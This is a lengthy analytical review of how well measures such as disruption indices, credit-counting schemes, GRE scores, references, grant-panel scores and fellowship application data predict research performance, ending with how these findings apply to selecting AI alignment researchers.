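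However, a measure that identifies famous papers may not identify disruptive ones. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, from sodium atoms. It won a share of the 2001 Nobel prize, but another group had already made a condensate from rubidium, and researchers usually cite the two together. The original index gives the sodium paper −0.55, while the new measure gives it +0.61 because it scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper but close to +1 against little-known papers on magnetic and optical traps.

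This happens because a paper can't have a negative score against a reference that has less than half as many citations as the paper. Famous papers have many more citations than most of their references, so they are almost bound to score high on the new measure. Of the 107 Nobel papers that the original index classed as developmental, 106 had positive scores on the new measure. Papers by larger teams also get more citations, so part of the rise in scores with team size may reflect impact rather than disruption.

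Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, team papers were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%. This supports the original claim that large teams more often extend existing work. It doesn't establish the claim that small teams more often disrupt it, since small teams could write fewer strongly developmental papers without writing more disruptive ones.

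Researchers also disagree about what D measures. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) argues that it mainly measures whether a paper displaces its most cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* (Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) compared several versions of the index with experts' judgements of whether papers reported something new. A later review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023), found that some modified versions agreed better with other evidence than the original did. It concluded that the index needs more research before anyone uses it to evaluate researchers, and the dispute since then has strengthened that conclusion.

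### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can divide the work differently. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) used 89,575 statements in which authors reported what each of them had done. People who conceived, designed, supervised or wrote up the research counted as leaders, and people who only collected data, ran analyses or commented counted as supporters. A team's flatness is its share of leaders, so a team of six with two leaders scores 0.33 and a team in which everyone leads scores 1.

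Flatter teams combined ideas in more unusual ways, and their papers did less to develop existing ideas. These papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Leaders published more in hierarchical teams, while supporters published more in flat ones. These patterns held when the same person moved between flatter and more hierarchical teams, although Xu and colleagues say the causes are unclear. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which measures hierarchy by differences in career length, also links flat teams to higher impact.

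Most of the 16.4 million papers Xu and colleagues studied had no statement of who did what, so they used a model to infer it, partly from each author's career length, citations and earlier papers. A team labelled flat may therefore be one with several established researchers, whose work might have lasted longer anyway. They controlled for career length, which removes some of this problem. They also measured developmental work by reversing the sign of D, so that result depends on the disputed index.

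One study found that the share of teams in which fewer than half the authors led rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses statements from 150,817 papers, finds that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers, though hierarchical teams still dominate in East Asia. The two studies cover different papers and periods, so their findings do not necessarily conflict.

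### How counting changes a ranking

None of this determines how much credit each member of a team should get. Suppose Nora has written four papers alone, and Omar has written twelve papers, each with five co-authors. Every paper has 30 citations.

| Measure | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, full counting | 4 | 12 |
| Papers, fractional counting | 4 | 2 |
| Citations, full counting | 120 | 360 |
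| Citations, fractional counting | 120 | 60 |
| h-index | 4 | 12 |
| h-index after dividing each paper's citations by the number of authors | 4 | 5 |
| h-index after dividing by the square root of the number of authors | 4 | 12 |

Omar ranks first under full counting. When credit is divided, Nora has twice as many fractional citations as Omar, but Omar has a slightly higher fractional h-index because Nora has only four papers and her h-index cannot exceed that number.

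Omar would need to have done a third of the work on each paper to have contributed as much as Nora. That is plausible if he designed the projects and wrote the drafts. If he only ran one instrument, he may have done less than the sixth that fractional counting credits to him.

Vladlen Koltun and David Hafner tested such measures in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, using the 1,000 most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. The h-index's rank correlation with awards five years later had fallen from 0.32 to 0.24 by 2014. The correlation for the version that divides citations by the number of authors held steady, at 0.34 in 1994, 0.36 in 2004 and 0.33 in 2014. This version also did better than those that divide credit in other ways, including by square roots.

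The h-index did worst in physics, where its correlation with awards that researchers had already won fell from 0.34 in 2010 to zero by 2019. Over roughly the same period, the average number of co-authors per paper among these physicists rose from 121 (in 2004) to 952. Large collaborations list every member on every paper, so thousands of people can have similar citation records. The correlation also fell among researchers who averaged no more than 100 co-authors per paper, so large collaborations were not the only cause.

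Koltun and Hafner's sample may exaggerate the problem because they picked researchers by total citations under full counting, which brings in many members of large collaborations. Awards are also an imperfect test of fractional counting, because prize committees usually honour individuals and may overlook good work whose credit is hard to assign. Fractional counting favours people with few co-authors, so it could predict awards partly because committees tend to favour the same people.

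Fractional counting may penalize collaboration only slightly. With the citation figures from the 1990s, an author of a two-person paper would get 87% of the credit for a typical solo paper, and would earn more credit per hour if collaborating saved more than 13% of their time.

### Estimating one person's contribution

Equal division ignores who the co-authors are. A better method compares how the same people do with different partners. Suppose each person adds a fixed amount to the chance that a joint paper becomes highly cited, as in the previous section's model of co-authors. If Iris and Jonas succeed with 20% of their joint papers, Iris and Kofi with 16%, and Jonas and Kofi with 8%, then Iris must add 14 percentage points, Jonas 6 and Kofi 2.

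If Iris and Jonas had only worked together, we could estimate their total of 20% but not each person's share. Even with data from all three pairs, and 100 papers from each pair, the gap between Iris and Jonas would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Such models can help find patterns across thousands of careers, but they are of little use for assessing someone with eight papers.

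*Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) used a related method on 24 million articles and 3.9 million patents, following people across collaborations to estimate each person's citation index. Teams had a substantial advantage over solo work even after the study accounted for who was on the team, but the advantage shrank when the members' indices were far apart. A team's impact was usually close to the harmonic mean of its members' indices, which is nearer to the lowest index than an ordinary average is. For two people with indices of 10 and 40, the harmonic mean is 16 and the ordinary average is 25.

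This affects how much credit a junior researcher should get for a successful paper with a star. If the star has an index of 40 and their joint papers average 30 citations, then, ignoring the general advantage of teamwork, an ordinary average implies an index of 20 for the junior researcher, and the harmonic mean implies 24. If weaker partners hold a team back, a successful collaboration is better evidence about both researchers. But stars may save their best projects for their best collaborators, which would produce a similar pattern even if weaker partners didn't hold teams back.

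Ahmadpoor and Jones found that their index was better than existing measures at predicting the impact of papers left out of the estimates and at identifying members of the US National Academy of Sciences. This is good evidence that information about co-authors is useful, though academy members have much longer records than most job applicants.

### Reading solo and team records

A solo paper is good evidence that its author can do a whole project. In Shockley's terms, they cleared every hurdle, from finding the problem to satisfying the referees, even if a supervisor or colleague gave advice. One solo paper may therefore be better evidence of a young researcher's independence than several papers with many authors. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can do research that needs several kinds of expertise, or whether other people would want to work with them.

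We can infer less from a researcher's lack of solo papers than we once could. In Huang and Xie's data, single authors wrote 49% of papers from the 1950s but 13% of those from the 2010s. It is normal for a laboratory biologist to have no solo papers, so a committee that required one would mostly be selecting for field and type of work.

When a researcher's record comes from teamwork, it is useful to know what they did and how often their collaborators changed. If Omar wrote twelve papers, all with the same five people, his record would hardly distinguish him from them. If he wrote them with four unrelated groups and the papers did well each time, he would be a more likely cause of the success. He might only be good at choosing groups, but that is also a useful skill.

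Contribution statements can help show who did what, although the authors write them and may be generous to one another. Guessing someone's role from their publication record is less reliable. When Xu and colleagues used a model to label authors as leaders or supporters, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for studying millions of papers but not for deciding whether to hire one person.

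A junior researcher's role also depends on the team they joined. Someone who spent three years collecting data in a hierarchical group may have few papers and no evidence of leadership because nobody gave them a project to lead. Their record is then weak evidence for or against their ability, and a small project of their own would show more about it than another paper on which they are the seventh of twelve authors.

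## Tests, grades, references and expert judgement as predictors

Universities choosing doctoral students and laboratories hiring new graduates often have no papers to judge, so they have to rely on test scores, grades, references and interviews. Studies of these predictors usually report predictive validity, the correlation between a measure taken at selection and later performance.

### Admission tests and undergraduate grades

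Many American graduate programmes have used the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) to choose students. The general tests cover verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and either analysis or writing. The subject tests cover knowledge of one field, such as chemistry. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) combined results for 82,659 students.

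The first figure in each cell of the table is the average correlation among students who enrolled. For the tests, the second figure is an estimate for everyone who applied. In the rows for grades and ratings, the second figure is also corrected for errors in measuring performance. This is the only correction made for undergraduate grades.

| Later outcome | Verbal test | Quantitative test | Subject test | Undergraduate grades |
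|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate grades | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.21, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.41 | 0.28, 0.30 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23, 0.42 | 0.25, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.35 |
| Finishing the degree | 0.14, 0.18 | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.39 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Papers and conference talks | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.08, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.21 | No data |
| Citations | 0.13, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.24 | No data |

The general tests predicted grades and ratings moderately well but had little relationship with the number of papers. The subject tests were the best predictors of every outcome in the table. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that these tests may measure interest as well as knowledge, since people who like a subject tend to spend longer studying it.

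The evidence on research output is old and narrow. Most of the data on papers and all of the data on citations come from a 1966 study of people who had applied for National Science Foundation fellowships.

A newer review, *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2023), is much less favourable to the tests. It found that GRE scores explained 4% of the variance in graduate grades, equivalent to a correlation of 0.2. This is close to the uncorrected figures in the table, so the two reviews differ more over the corrections than over the raw results. The newer review also reports that 61.6% of the results it collected were not statistically significant, and it treats these as showing no predictive value. But if the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 50 students would find no statistically significant result about 70% of the time.

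### Biomedical students at two universities

*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) followed students who entered a doctoral programme at Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011. GRE quantitative and verbal scores predicted first-semester grades, but none of the general test scores predicted who would finish the doctorate, win a fellowship or publish more first-author papers. Students with better undergraduate grades were somewhat more likely to finish, but they did not publish more.

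Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, found similar results for 280 students at the University of North Carolina (UNC). They divided the students into four groups, from those with at least three first-author papers to those with no papers. The groups did not differ significantly in test scores or undergraduate grades.

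### Range restriction

Both universities had data only on students they had admitted, nearly all of whom had good scores. Range restriction could therefore have hidden a relationship that exists among applicants in general. If a programme selects on test scores alone and the relationship is a straight line, the correlation among its students is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among applicants, and u is the standard deviation of the students' scores divided by that of the applicants' scores.

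*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (Bridgeman and Cline, 2022) reports that the standard deviation of quantitative scores is 9.5 among everyone who takes the test, but was just under 6 in two selective chemistry programmes and about 4 in two computer engineering programmes. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with some outcome among all test takers, the correlation would fall to 0.19 among the chemistry students and 0.13 among the engineering students, because their scores differ less while their motivation, supervisors and luck differ as much as before. An extra point on the test would still predict the same gain in performance.

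When a programme lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, a test that predicts output among applicants can fail to predict it among enrolled students. Suppose applicants score 1, 2 or 3 on a test and 1, 2 or 3 on their references, all nine combinations are equally common, and later output is the sum of the two scores. The test then explains half of the variance in applicants' output. Now suppose a programme rejects everyone with a total below 4, and those with a total of 5 or 6 go to more famous universities. The students who enrol all have a total of 4, so their output is the same whatever their test scores. Vanderbilt made similar trade-offs by requiring applicants with low GRE scores to excel in some other part of the application.

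For papers, though, the Vanderbilt result hardly disagrees with the earlier estimate by Kuncel and colleagues, so there is little for range restriction to explain. They estimated a correlation of 0.11 for all applicants. Quantitative scores had a standard deviation of 67 at Vanderbilt, compared with over 100 among applicants nationally, which would reduce the correlation there to 0.07 or less. The Vanderbilt study had data on the papers of only 271 students, so even if the earlier estimate were correct, it had at most about a one in four chance of detecting a correlation that small.

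Range restriction explains less of the disagreement about who finishes. If the correlation of 0.20 among applicants held at Vanderbilt, a student whose quantitative score was one standard deviation higher should be 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to finish, assuming a standard deviation of 100 to 150 among applicants. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points less likely to 3 points more likely. But Kuncel and colleagues had already found that this relationship varied widely between samples and was sometimes absent.

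Bridgeman and Cline, who come from the company that makes the GRE, also offer the weaker argument that none of the Vanderbilt students with three or more first-author papers had a quantitative score below 550. But with an average of 693 and a standard deviation of 67, only about 2% of all the students would be expected to score that low, so the productive students had high scores because almost everyone in the programme did.

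Their own data are more persuasive. In the chemistry programmes, 30% of students in the bottom quarter for quantitative scores dropped out, compared with 14% of those in the top quarter. In computer engineering, the rates were 37% and 24%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The best way to avoid range restriction is to admit people without looking at their scores. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) studied a Vanderbilt programme that did this. Its students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile and were unrelated to how well they did. However, Bridgeman and Cline note that the programme had only 32 students, 28 of whom earned a doctorate. With so few students, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study can rule out a strong relationship but could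 have missed a weaker one that is still useful.

Successful scientists with low scores are also weak evidence against a test. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) describes a study in which winners of competitive astronomy fellowships had widely varying scores on the physics subject test. Even if test scores and output were correlated at 0.3, 29% of people in the top tenth for output would have below-average scores.

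### References and research experience

The referees' ratings were the only part of the application that predicted papers at UNC. Each applicant had three referees, typically former research supervisors, who rated the applicant from "exceptional" (1) to "below average" (5). The table groups students by the average of their three ratings.

| Average rating | Students | First-author papers per student |
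|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1.33 | 78 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 62 | 1.15 |
| Worse than 2 | 38 | 1.13 |

Another 73 students had an average of 1.67, and their output did not differ significantly from the top group's. If students with three ratings published as much on average as the whole sample, the correlation between ratings and papers works out at about 0.2. That is about the same as Kuncel and colleagues' estimate for the subject tests, which UNC did not require.

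Hall and colleagues tested seven predictors, so one might have looked significant by chance. The result for references remains significant after a standard correction for this. But the pattern was not entirely consistent, because students who published nothing had slightly better ratings than those who had only been middle authors. The ratings also did not significantly predict which students would finish or how long they would take.

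The amount of earlier research experience did not predict how much the UNC students published. They averaged 18 months, and the most and least productive groups had about the same amount. An earlier study of 52 students at another university had linked research experience to success as judged by faculty. Nearly all the UNC students had substantial research experience, so the study cannot show whether some is better than none. It suggests only that a committee learns little from a third year of laboratory experience that it didn't know after two.

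Interviews did not predict output either. Applicants usually had five half-hour interviews, and the 142 students with enough recorded scores published about the same amount whether or not their interviewers had been enthusiastic. The interviewers may still have helped UNC reject some unsuitable applicants, since the study could not follow people who were rejected. References predicted output better, possibly because a former supervisor has watched the applicant deal with failed experiments for months.

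References may become less informative if committees rely on them more. UNC's referees had little reason to think the choice between "exceptional" and "outstanding" mattered much. If they knew it decided who got in, more of them would probably choose "exceptional" for everyone.

### How well panels rank proposals and applicants

Funders often ask a panel of experts to judge promise directly. The NIH gives each proposal a percentile based on its panel's scores, where 0 is best. An analysis of over 130,000 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008 compared proposals from the same panel and year. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 20% fewer citations to the resulting papers. The difference was still 15% after controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and university, so the panels apparently noticed something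 in the proposals that was not visible in the applicants' records.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Among these grants, scores explained less than 1% of the variance in productivity. When a grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

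Fang and colleagues also calculate that if the NIH could fund only half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. Their other figures imply about 53%, so the scores may be even less useful for identifying the more cited grants than the 58% suggests.

This is another case of range restriction. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 29, compared with 5.6 among these grants. If the relationship were linear over the whole range, the correlation of 0.09 among these grants would correspond to about 0.4 among all applications. That is probably too high, because the original analysis found that the relationship was steepest among the best scores and weaker further down. Nobody can check the estimate, because the rejected projects were not funded.

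Averages can also differ a lot even when the share of explained variance is low. Each one-point increase in percentile was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants at the 1st percentile would be expected to receive about 180 more citations than those at the 20th. The average funded grant received 291.

Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers should only identify the best 20% of applications, and the NIH could then choose among these at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its programmes. Funding a random half of the top 20% instead of the better-scored half would yield about 50 fewer citations per grant, a sixth of the average, by the same straight-line estimate. A lottery would be worthwhile if the reviewers' time it saved was worth more than the lost citations.

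Panels that choose people have a similar record. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) studied applications to the Dutch research council for the social sciences. The council was good at separating applicants with above-average publication records from the rest. But the 275 successful applicants did not have significantly more papers or citations than the 275 best-reviewed unsuccessful ones.

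That study looked at what applicants had done before they applied, whereas *Early career grants, performance, and careers* (Van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2015) examined how early-career applicants performed afterwards. The winners did somewhat better than the rejected applicants as a whole, but no better than the best performers among them. The second comparison understates how good the selection was, because it leaves out the applicants the panel was right to reject. Still, it shows that the panel rejected a good number of applicants who did as well as those it chose.

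*Getting off to a flying start?*, a study by CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, compared applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a grant that lets recent PhDs work abroad. Over the next five years, the two groups did not differ significantly in papers, citations or the chance that they stopped publishing. Panels seem able to reject weak applicants, but their judgement adds little when they choose between two good ones.

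### Structured interviews and work samples

Researchers who study hiring have examined other ways of choosing people, though mostly for jobs outside research. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same planned questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares revised estimates of how well these methods predict job performance with an influential set from 1998. Results vary between workplaces, so the last column gives a value that the correlation should exceed in about nine workplaces out of ten.

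| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Exceeded in nine out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

A more recent estimate for tests of mental ability is lower still, at 0.23.

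Most of the estimates fell because the earlier reviews had corrected too much for range restriction. They measured the restriction in studies that tested applicants, then applied the same correction to studies that tested current employees, which made up about 80% of the total. Employers had usually not chosen those employees by the test in question, so their scores were hardly restricted.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the GRE, because students submitted their scores when they applied. But it may apply to the figures for papers and citations, because the 1966 study covered fellowship applicants, not people a programme had already selected. The uncorrected correlations may therefore be closer to the truth.

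In other jobs, as at UNC, years of experience predicted little, and evidence of how someone does the actual work predicted more. A laboratory could give candidates a work sample, such as analysing an unfamiliar dataset or finding the flaw in an experiment, and score all the answers in the same way. But the hiring studies measured job performance, not discoveries, so a work sample might predict a researcher's output less well. It also favours people who have already learned the job over those who would learn it quickly.

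Kuncel and colleagues recommend that committees add up scores by a fixed rule, because research in many settings has found that this predicts better than overall impressions. Hall and colleagues recommend judging applications as a whole, but they looked at each predictor separately and did not test whether judging them this way works.

### What a weak predictor is worth

A correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 explains less than a tenth of the variance, yet it can be valuable to someone with many applicants. Suppose that the logarithm of later output follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that a funder chooses the top tenth of applicants on a predictor whose correlation with log output is r. The average output of the chosen group, divided by the average for all applicants, is:

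Φ(rσ − 1.28) / 0.1

As before, Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the results when σ is 1, along with those for choosing the top half. The last column lists findings of about the same strength, though none is a correlation with log output.

| Correlation | Top tenth chosen | Top half chosen | Findings of similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times the average | 1.1 times | General GRE tests and papers |
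| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | Subject tests or UNC references and papers |
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | Work samples and job performance |
| 0.4 | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | Structured interviews and job performance |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | Subject tests and faculty ratings |

If a predictor has a correlation of 0.3 with output, a funder who used it to choose 10 people out of 100 could expect as much output from them as from 16 chosen at random. If the funder had to take half of the applicants, the same predictor would raise average output by only about a quarter.

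These figures assume that the predictor and log output follow a joint normal distribution, that everyone chosen accepts, and that being chosen does not itself change a person's output. They also require the correlation among applicants. A correlation from people who had already passed a similar selection would make the predictor look less valuable than it is.

The gains from selection are also larger when output is more unequal, provided that the predictor works equally well. Among the physicists with long careers described earlier, the top 1% wrote 4% of the papers, which implies a σ of about 0.58. The top tenth on the predictor would then produce 1.3 times the average with a correlation of 0.3, and 1.6 times with a correlation of 0.5.

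For a laboratory with one post to fill, the chance of choosing well matters more than the average of a group. Kuncel and colleagues calculate that when a predictor correlates 0.1 with performance, choosing people who score in the top tenth on it raises the share who perform above average from 50% to 57%. The subject tests correlate 0.41 with graduate grades, which gives a share of 78%, but only 0.21 with papers, which gives about 65%.

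Combining several weak predictors can give a better prediction than using one alone. Two unrelated predictors that each have a correlation of 0.2 with log output have a combined correlation of 0.28. Selecting the top tenth of candidates on both predictors instead of one raises their average output from 1.4 to nearly 1.6 times that of the pool. If the two predictors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the combined correlation is only 0.23. A committee that already has test scores will therefore usually learn more from a supervisor's reference or a work sample than from another test, which would overlap more with the scores it has.

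## How far the findings apply to AI alignment research

Most of the evidence on research careers comes from people who published in journals for decades, usually while working at universities. Few alignment researchers have had careers like that. Alignment research includes methods for training AI systems to do what people intend, tests for dangerous or deceptive behaviour, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and mathematical theory. Most of the available figures are for AI safety as a whole, which also covers risks such as misuse.

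### Who does alignment research and what they produce

AI companies, universities, government institutes, nonprofit organisations and independent researchers all do alignment work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, dividing the credit for each paper among institutions. The academic institutions in the sample had 438 such papers, or 14% of their papers on generative AI, and the companies had 255, or 20% of theirs. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation.

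Counts of papers leave out much of what alignment researchers produce. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey of early fellows, 68% had published alignment research. Posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum, were the most common form, and 45% had written one. Alignment researchers also produce code, datasets and tests of AI models. Companies keep some of their work private, sometimes because it concerns unreleased models.

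Most people who have published on AI safety have a very short record in it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. Only 22% of authors had more than one paper in the dataset, and about 16,000 had exactly one. Some have long records in other fields, and some newcomers will write more, but their work in this field so far gives a funder little to judge.

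### Which predictors carry over

Nobody has measured most of the predictors from older sciences in alignment, so their value there is largely a matter of inference.

Early output probably predicts later output, as it does in computer science, because alignment researchers face the same hurdles as other scientists. But output is harder to observe in alignment. Someone who spends a year testing unreleased models at a company may have nothing to show an outside employer, and a weekly forum post may make a researcher look extremely productive. The figures on persistence in other fields also come from careers of at least 25 years, and hardly anyone has worked in alignment that long.

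Citations to a short record of work depend heavily on luck. If the variances that Sinatra and colleagues found in physics also held in alignment, the average impact of three comparable works would have a reliability of about 0.40. A researcher whose average was above the median would then have a 72% chance of being above the median in Q. But most candidates' works are not comparable. A conference paper, a forum post and a software tool reach different audiences, and any rule for combining their impact adds error. The physics figures also use ten years of citations, and funders in a field this young can rarely wait that long.

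Citations also may not measure what alignment funders want. Suppose Priya builds a test that leads a company to delay releasing a dangerous model, and Sam publishes a training method that makes chatbots more helpful. Sam's paper may collect thousands of citations because many companies want more helpful chatbots, while Priya may never publish her test. A funder who wants to reduce the risks from AI would probably value Priya's work more. Citations are still useful evidence in parts of the field where researchers publish openly and build on one another's methods, such as interpretability. Citations from other alignment papers are probably more informative than the total count, since they come from people working on the same problems.

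Alignment topics also change quickly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that, up to March 2025, AI companies had published little on the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By October 2026, researchers at OpenAI were each running agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher's best work may therefore concern systems that companies have stopped using by the time a committee reads it. In other sciences, impact falls when researchers move far from their earlier work. If that also holds in alignment, a strong record on an old topic predicts less about future work than it would in a stable field. Someone who has done good work on two or three unrelated topics has shown that they can adapt, but few people have been in the field long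 enough to do that.

A researcher's workplace probably matters at least as much in alignment as in other sciences. Zhang and colleagues found that professors at prestigious universities publish more largely because they have more students and postdocs. Some alignment employers also provide computing power, access to unreleased models and large numbers of AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000, far more than most independent researchers could spend. The figure uses list prices and measures spending rather than results, but it is large enough to make comparisons between company and independent researchers unreliable. If one of each has produced equally good work, the independent researcher may well be more able. The prestige of a candidate's university is harder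 to interpret, because the data on prominent researchers do not show whether it matters less in younger fields.

Mentors are scarce. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme, or about 22 for each of its roughly 100 mentors. Being chosen from so many applicants is evidence of ability, but it also brings advantages that rejected applicants do not get. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 who replied, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Mentors therefore seem able to help alignment researchers in all the ways they might help researchers in other sciences, though successful fellows were probably more likely to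 answer, and people are poor judges of what caused their own success.

Team research makes it hard to divide credit in alignment, as in other fields. The *Mind the Gap!* dataset has 3.2 times as many authors as papers, and the average paper must have more than 3.2 authors because some people wrote several papers. Company reports on new models can list hundreds. Fractional counting would give each of 200 authors half a percent of the credit, including the person who designed the main safety test. A researcher's exact description of what they did, confirmed by colleagues, is better evidence than full or fractional counting.

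### Application scores and mentors' ratings

The best direct evidence on selecting alignment researchers comes from 31 analyses that the MATS fellowship published of its own records, covering how it chose fellows and how they did (MATS, 2026). For its tenth programme, in summer 2026, about 600 of the 2,200 applicants reached the final stage, where mentors ranked their preferred applicants, and about 120 received offers. Language models graded the earlier stages and produced a combined score for research skill, technical skill and soft skills.

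When one applicant ranked by a mentor and one ranked by none were picked at random, the ranked applicant had the higher combined score 82% of the time. This was partly because applicants with low scores never reached the mentors. Among those who did, the figure was 68%. Adding a test of research taste, meaning judgement about which research is worth doing, might raise the accuracy by about five percentage points, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but the improvement was not quite statistically significant. These results are about which applicants mentors choose, and mentors could be choosing badly.

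To find out whether the choices were good, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with the ratings that mentors gave fellows during the programme. MATS made the same comparison for a standard programming test in *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and for reviewers' scores of fellows' research plans in *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* The table combines the results. The adjusted figures in the fourth row allow for the number of inputs, which, judging by the descriptions, is about five for the seventh cohort and nine for the others.

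| | Seventh cohort | Eighth cohort | Ninth cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one on the programming test | 71% | 70% | 78% |
| Correlation of the programming test with mentors' ratings | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Variance in mentors' ratings that the whole application explained | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of inputs | About 0% | 23% | 12% |
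| Correlation of research-plan scores with mentors' ratings | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of research-plan scores with number of later publications | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.04 |

The fellowship's summary puts the share of variance explained at under 25% in one place and at most about 25% in another, but its own figures for two of the three cohorts are higher. Adjusting for chance matters more than this error. A model with five useless inputs would explain about 9% of the variance among 57 fellows by chance, so the 8% for the seventh cohort is no evidence that applications predicted anything.

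The adjusted figures for the other two cohorts correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.3. Those would be respectable for a hiring method, especially since everyone in the cohorts had already passed a very selective process. But they depend on the inputs having the best possible weights, and 60 people are too few to find those weights. No single input predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts. MATS concludes that it can probably identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the best fifth is largely guesswork. Grant panels are also better at rejecting weak applicants than at choosing between strong ones.

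### Why a useful test can look useless

In its analysis, MATS treats the programming test as the clearest failure, because it predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because selection could produce the same pattern even if the test does predict performance.

Suppose test scores correlate at 0.2 with performance among all applicants. Reviewers admit the tenth of applicants they judge best overall, and their judgements correlate at 0.45 with test scores and 0.5 with performance. An admitted applicant would then outscore a rejected one on the test about 75% of the time, much as in the real data. But among those admitted, test scores would correlate at only 0.02 with performance because, as with the GRE, applicants with poor scores got in only if they had other strengths.

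The results are therefore a good reason not to give the test more weight. But the fellowship would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores to find out whether it could safely drop the test.

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a harder practical test, a five-hour research-engineering exercise, for applicants to one part of the tenth programme. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the fellowship's combined score and the exercise results of the 87 people who completed it. All of them had already passed the earlier stages, so their combined scores differed little, and even among people like them the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. The six applicants who received offers averaged 32 points on the exercise, compared with 22 for the 80 whom the companies rejected after it, which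 shows that the companies took the exercise seriously. It is still unknown whether people who do well on it go on to do better research.

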